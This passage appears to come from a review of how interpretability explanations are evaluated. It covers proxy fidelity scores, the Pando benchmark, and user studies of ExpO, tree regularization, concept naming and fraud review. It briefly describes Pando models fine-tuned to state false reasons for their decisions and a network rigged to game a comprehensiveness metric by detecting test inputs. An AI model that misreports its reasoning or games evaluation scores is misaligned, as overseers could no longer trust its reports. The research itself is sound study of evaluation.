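An explanation that fits ordinary test data may fail on unusual inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences such as "([ ])". They then simplified the models by reducing the numbers that control attention to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified models made nearly the same predictions as the originals. On new patterns, the originals were still almost perfect, but the simplified models often differed from them.

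A second simplification, which made each position attend to a single earlier bracket, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied either simplified model would have misjudged how the original handles unfamiliar inputs.

Eshbaugh found a similar problem with house prices. He trained a network on the middle 80% of incomes and fitted a linear formula to it. The formula's $R^2$ against the network was about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 in the poorest tenth of the data. In the richest tenth it was again about 0.65, even though the network was less accurate there. The formula predicted prices better than the network did in that tenth, but clearly worse in the middle range. The bank could run such a test with applicants from a recession year or a new region.

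### Models with a known rule

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they know what the model computes. Training on synthetic data doesn't guarantee this, because a network may not learn the formula that generated its data. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) therefore built the rules into the models by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about car purchases, films or policy violations.

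Each input has ten named fields, and each model follows its own random decision tree, which tests one to four of those fields. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of new inputs. They trained a third of the models to state the true rule as their reason, a third to state a false rule based on other fields, and a third to give no reason.

The test of an interpretability method has three steps:

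1. GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the method's output for those inputs.
2. It writes down the rule that it thinks the model follows.
3. GPT-4.1 applies this rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of the model's answers it predicts correctly.

The table shows results for models trained to give no reason. The last column is an F1 score, which combines the share of true fields that the written rule includes with the share of fields in the rule that are true.

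| Information besides the ten answers | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 4 fields | Average accuracy | Fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Model's reply to "because" | 97.0% | 87.1% | 64.2% | 57.3% | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| Logit lens (each layer's provisional output) | 94.6% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
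| Circuit tracing | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% | 73.3% | 60.2% |
| Gradients | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| RelP (a refined gradient method) | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 79.7% | 78.4% |

Only the two gradient methods helped consistently, and the benefit was modest. With four fields, even RelP reached only 61%, while always predicting the more common answer among the ten scored about 48%. RelP was much better at finding the right fields than at recovering the whole rule. A program that searched for trees consistent with the ten answers, with no access to the model's internals, averaged 77.1%. That was better than three of the methods that had access, although the program had the advantage of searching only trees, and the rule was a tree.

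Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores beyond what the field's name and value explained. The figure for the logit lens was 2%, and its scores depended mostly on which field was being scored.

Asking the model for its reason worked best, with 81.8% accuracy, when the model had learned to tell the truth. When it had learned to give a false reason, asking lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%. The reply alone does not show which kind of model gave it.

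An explanation method that succeeds on Pando's planted rules may not succeed on ordinary models. Zhong and colleagues claim only that a fine-tuned model's answers follow a tree, not that the model stores its rule as one. The inputs also name every relevant field, whereas an ordinary language model may rely on unnamed patterns spread over many parts of the text.

Zhong and colleagues consider failure more informative because the task is simple. That is reasonable but not certain, because the sparse autoencoders and circuit tracer use components made for Gemma before the fine-tuning. They may therefore miss a newly planted rule but still pick up behaviour Gemma learned in its original training.

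### When the measure is the training target

A developer can add most of these measures to the training loss, as ExpO does with neighbourhood fidelity, but the measure then becomes weaker evidence. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains that the evidence linking a score to quality comes from systems that nobody designed to raise that score. Once developers optimise for the score, that link may no longer hold.

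The network trained jointly with a linear surrogate on the MAGIC data, for example, may have reduced the squared gap partly by moving its scores towards the decision threshold. If both models halve every score's distance from 0.5, the squared gap falls to a quarter but $R^2$ doesn't change, so $R^2$ would show that the surrogate fits no better relative to the spread of the scores. Similarly, a network penalised for its tree's path length could still behave in complicated ways in groups too small for the tree-fitting program to separate. The path length would fall, but so would fidelity in those groups, which is a good reason to report fidelity for tree-regularized networks.

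*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows how far a score can drift from what it should measure. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in a model's confidence after someone deletes the words that the explanation highlights:

$$f(\hat y\mid x)-f(\hat y\mid x\setminus e),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $e$ is the set of highlighted words. The paper adds a detector that recognises texts with words missing. For complete texts, the model behaves as before. For texts without the highlighted words, it reports almost no confidence in the original answer.

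On film reviews, this cheating raised the comprehensiveness score of one kind of explanation from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or the highlighted words. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the original score of every real method tested. The cheating was deliberate, but a network trained to raise the score could learn to do something similar if it can tell the test inputs from ordinary ones.

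Fidelity is better tested with a measure that training didn't optimise. Plumb and colleagues trained ExpO with one size of neighbourhood, then tested it on new data with a much smaller one and with a second explainer, MAPLE, which learns its neighbourhoods from an ensemble of trees. These checks rule out a network that merely memorised its training points, but they still measure the quality of a linear fit, which training optimised. Their user study was a more independent test because it measured whether people could use the explanations.

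### A short protocol

For the bank's network and its tree, a reasonable minimum would be:

1. **Held-out data.** Measure fidelity on applicants whom neither the network nor the tree learned from, including some from a different year or region. With 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 94% has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.
2. **Simple baselines.** Give the fidelity of the constant rule, and report agreement separately for approvals, refusals, borderline scores and relevant groups of people.
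3. **Several seeds.** Retrain the network and refit the tree at least five times, and report the range of results as well as the average.
4. **Accuracy beside fidelity.** Report how well the network, its tree and a tree trained directly on the outcomes predict who repays.
5. **One causal test.** Change an input that the tree uses, then one that it leaves out, while holding the others fixed. Choose changes that could plausibly occur, and compare the network's response with the tree's. If changing job tenure alters the network's decisions but the tree never tests tenure, the tree has left out something the network uses.

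## Do these explanations help the people who use them?

A decision tree can closely match a network's predictions and still be of little use to a loan officer who misreads it, ignores it or trusts it too much. Fidelity and similar scores don't measure this, because they are computed without users. Researchers have to run experiments with users to measure it, and have done so for only a few training-time methods.

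### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a proxy score, such as fidelity or average path length, without involving people. *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output for an input (forward simulation), or working out how to change an input to get a different output (counterfactual simulation). *Application-grounded* evaluation gives domain experts the real task, or part of it, and measures whether the explanation helps them do it better, for example by finding more errors.

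Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxy scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or penalty. Tree regularization only partly meets this condition. Researchers have long treated small decision trees as readable, but Wu and colleagues only estimated how long a path people can follow and didn't time anyone doing so.

| Method | Level of the main evidence | What people did |
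|---|---|---|
| Predictor and witnesses | Proxy scores | – |
| ScoresActivation | Proxy scores | – |
| Tree regularization | Proxy scores, plus doctors' comments | Read the trees |
| ExpO | Simplified task | Changed inputs to raise a predicted price |
| FLINT | Simplified task | Judged descriptions of visual attributes |
| Conditional curves | Simplified task | Answered questions about plots |
| Steerling-8B | Simplified task | Named concepts and rated names |
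| REAL-X | Simplified task with experts | Ranked selected parts of X-rays |

REAL-X comes closest to the third level, but its study didn't compare radiologists' diagnoses with and without the method's help. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanations for language models, notes that application-grounded evaluation is rare in that field too, because it takes a lot of time and each study covers only one application.

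### The ExpO user study

ExpO trains a network so that a linear formula fits it well near each input. Plumb and colleagues tested whether this helps people who dislike a prediction and want to know what to change, a common reason for wanting an explanation. Participants saw a network's predicted price for a house and had to raise that prediction by a fixed amount. At each step they changed one feature by a set amount and then received a new explanation. Plumb and colleagues counted the steps each person needed to reach the target range.

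Each participant worked with two networks side by side, one trained with ExpO and one trained normally, starting from the same house. Which network appeared as "Condition A" was random. The screen replaced the features' names with labels such as "Item 7" and showed only the size of each expected effect, so pressing "+" was supposed to raise the price by the number shown. When the explanation was inaccurate, the price might not rise by that amount. In one example, a participant pressed "+" for Item 7 on the normal network and the price fell.

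Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person completed five rounds with each network, for a total of 600 rounds. Most rounds took between 5 and 20 steps, but a few took hundreds, probably because people clicked at random. Plumb and colleagues dropped everyone with a round in the longest 1% (a cutoff of 150 steps), which left 54 people.

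| | ExpO network | Normal network | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach the target | 8.00 | 11.45 | – |
| Participants who found its explanations more useful | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Participants who found its price changes closer to what they expected | 26 | 11 | 17 |

With the ExpO network, participants needed 30% fewer steps, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). On each of the two preference questions, about half of the participants preferred the ExpO network, and most of the others had no preference. The evidence for these preferences is weaker (p = 0.012 and p = 0.042).

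Some participants who preferred the normal network seem to have liked it because its explanations were unreliable. They mostly wrote about how quickly they could reach the target, and Plumb and colleagues think unexpected jumps happened to land them in the target range. The number of steps therefore depends on luck as well as understanding, although here the jumps would have made the normal network look better.

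Hiding the names kept participants from using what they already knew about house prices, so the study isolates how well they could use the numbers in the explanation. But it also removed much of what people do with explanations in practice. A refused loan applicant knows she can pay off a debt more easily than double her income, whereas the study treated all changes as equally practical. An auditor might notice that a feature has an implausible effect, but not if the feature is labeled "Item 7". Because the explanations were local, participants also never saw a description of the whole network, so the result doesn't show that ExpO would help someone audit a lending policy.

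Both networks came with explanations, so the comparison can't fully separate better explanations from a network that is simply easier to control. Plumb and colleagues partly addressed this with a program that did the same task using only the explanations. It chose feature $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=-\lambda\,\bigl|\,|c_i|-|y-t|\,\bigr|,$$

where $c_i$ is the feature's coefficient in the explanation, $y$ is the current prediction, $t$ is the target, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the program follows the explanation. Suppose the price has to rise by 0.3 and two features have coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1. With $\lambda=10$, the program picks the first with a probability of 88%. With $\lambda=0$ it ignores the explanation and picks at random, so any advantage for the ExpO network at that setting would come from the network itself.

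The program, which can't learn from experience, also did better with the ExpO network. This supports Plumb and colleagues' view that learning didn't cause the difference. They also found no clear change in the number of steps over the five rounds.

They conclude that fidelity and stability remain good proxies for usefulness even after a developer optimises them directly. One pair of networks on one dataset is weak evidence for such a general claim. The task also closely resembles what neighbourhood fidelity measures, because participants used the explanations to predict the effects of small changes.

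### What doctors made of the trees

The evidence that people can use global trees is much more informal. Wu and colleagues showed trees from their tree-regularized sepsis network to one clinical expert. He found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because its tests, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen, all relate to how well a patient is breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was harder to accept because it predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others with it.

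This finding is useful because it gives the developers something specific to investigate. The expert's reaction led to hypotheses about how variables missing from the data had affected training. A list of important features would probably not have prompted these hypotheses, since age and organ failure are each reasonable predictors of death and only their combination looked wrong.

The developers would first need to check whether the network behaves as the tree suggests. The mortality tree's fidelity was only 81%, so the strange predictions could be errors in the tree. Running the network on the young patients in those branches would settle this. The ventilation tree had a fidelity of 90%, but the expert's approval doesn't show that it is faithful, because he judged its plausibility, meaning whether its tests made medical sense.

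His comments don't measure whether the trees help, because the exercise had no right answers to score and nothing to compare the trees with. He might have found a tree from an ordinary network just as sensible. To measure a benefit, Wu and colleagues could have had two groups of clinicians review the same predictions, one with the trees and one without, and counted how many known errors each group caught.

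An intensive-care specialist also looked at nine of the trees for separate regions and found that the regions matched how he already grouped patients. He noticed that the trees for sedation and ventilation were alike and suggested defining new regions by ventilation status as well as organ failure. He also asked whether oxygen could appear higher up in a tree, to make its effect on ventilation clearer. Since different trees can compute the same function, a developer might be able to do this without changing the network. An HIV specialist could work through the logic of the trees for his field, which is direct evidence of simulability, but from one person.

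### Do Steerling's concept names make sense?

Steerling-8B splits each token's score into contributions from concepts, many of them named by a language model. A name could sound sensible even if the texts grouped under it had no meaningful connection, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people in two phases.

Participants judged each concept by a list of words that were unusually common in the texts labelled with it. The measure for a word $w$ and concept $c$ is

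$$\text{lift}(w,c)=\frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

If "paperback" appears in 2% of the texts about publishers and 0.1% of all texts, its lift is 20.

In the first phase, nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts from different subject areas, without the concepts' names. They wrote their own name for each list they saw and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The 303 ratings averaged 3.52. People found a recognisable concept 55% of the time, were unsure 27%, and considered the list incoherent 17%.

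In the second phase, eight people rated how well several candidate names fitted each of 34 word lists. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. Some candidates were wrong answers taken from other concepts that were close either in meaning or in the subject classification.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 | 205 |
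| Another participant | 3.50 | 402 |
| Concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 | 205 |
| Nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

In direct comparisons, the language model's name beat a human one 62% of the time (confidence interval 58% to 66%). Its lead was 0.22 points for the least coherent word lists and over 0.5 for the others. Madsen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was naming real patterns, since its advantage should not depend on coherence if it were just inventing plausible names. However, the comparison wasn't quite equal, because the model was given 50 to 100 of the tags that made up each concept, while the people who wrote names had only the word list.

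Participants' agreement on coherence in the first phase was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43. This is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the word lists rather than between raters. For 53% of the lists, participants agreed unanimously on whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Madsen and colleagues note that some concepts need expert knowledge that participants may have lacked, and that people judged the names against word lists instead of the original texts. They also point out that the study tests the naming method and doesn't certify each concept. The second phase covered only about one in a thousand of the named concepts.

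The study shows that most of these names make sense to people, but not that anyone makes better decisions with them. The word lists came from texts that a separate program had labelled, so the study didn't involve Steerling-8B's outputs. A person could understand the name "home loans" and still not be able to predict what the model will write when that concept is active, or to tell when the model has made a mistake.

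### Predicting what a model will do

Forward and counterfactual simulation test this more directly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests on classifiers of film reviews and census records. The participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They repeated the test after studying the same examples with explanations. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of its prediction for the original input.

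Only the explanation was added between rounds, so any consistent improvement should come from it. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so participants couldn't succeed just by guessing the true answer.

They compared LIME with three other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same. A prototype model, which must be trained for the purpose, shows the learned example most similar to the input. The decision-boundary method shows a short series of edits that flips the prediction. The table combines the results of both tests and shows participants' ratings of each explanation on a scale from 1 to 7.

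| Explanation | Reviews: change in accuracy (points) | Reviews: rating | Census: change in accuracy (points) | Census: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.8 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.9 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | 4.5 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| All four together | +3.8 | 4.5 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Only LIME on census records clearly improved accuracy, from a baseline of about 71%. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead, prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. They made 20 comparisons across both analyses, and about one in 20 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Most margins of error were around 10 points either way. These results therefore don't rule out that the other methods help, but 39 completed tests and 2,166 answers provide little evidence that they do.

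Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped them. On census records, they gave the combined explanation the second-highest rating, although it hardly changed their accuracy. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model's output correctly. This is a reason to be cautious about the preferences in the ExpO study, though not about the number of steps.

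Other studies have had similar results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites one in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about the image.

### Noticing when a model is wrong

Inaccurate explanations could account for some of these failures. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) ruled this out by using linear models and showing some participants the exact formula. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used two or eight features, and people saw either its coefficients or only its output. Every version made the same predictions, so only the presentation could cause a difference.

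In the first experiment, 1,250 people each guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. This supports the assumption behind tree regularization that people can simulate a short, visible rule more easily. But these participants didn't follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

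The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these errors. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical US levels.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula drew attention away from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from transparency almost disappeared for them. Both results fit the explanation, but the third experiment is weaker evidence because it changed the procedure for everyone.

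A loan officer using a tree could have the same problem. She might check that the tree's three tests lead to "approve" and overlook something odd in the application that none of them covers. The experiments suggest that it may help to have her form a view of the application before she sees the tree. However, the participants were members of the public using linear formulas, so experienced loan officers using trees might behave differently.

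### More confidence without more accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in a setting closer to a real workplace. Its 37 participants included professional fraud analysts, who worked in a realistic fraud-review system. In each of 3,735 case reviews, a participant saw a model's risk score, decided whether the case was risky, and reported how confident they were. Some reviews had no explanation, and the rest had a chart of Shapley values, computed in one of eight ways that differ mainly in how they treat missing features.

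None of the eight improved participants' performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage *automation bias*, in which people rely on a model without enough scrutiny. More confidence isn't harmful if people were too hesitant before, but here no gain in accuracy justified it.

The study also tested whether proxy scores predict which explanations help people. One score measured how quickly the model became uncertain as features were removed in order of importance. Another measured whether a few features accounted for most of the explanation. Neither score predicted well how clear participants found an explanation or how useful it was for their decisions.

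This seems to contradict the ExpO study, where better scores accompanied better performance. The tasks may explain the difference. ExpO's participants had to change a model's output, so they needed an accurate description of the model. The analysts had to decide whether a transaction was fraudulent, and they couldn't learn from even a perfect description of the model whether it was right about a particular case.

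Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that global explanations matter most for scientific understanding and for detecting bias, so an audit would test a regularized network's decision tree better than a task about single decisions would. Researchers could train loan networks to follow a hidden rule that penalizes applicants who recently changed jobs. Some auditors would get the tree from a regularized network, some would get a tree fitted to an ordinary network, and the rest could only query a network. Comparing the share of each group that found the rule would show whether changing the training had helped.
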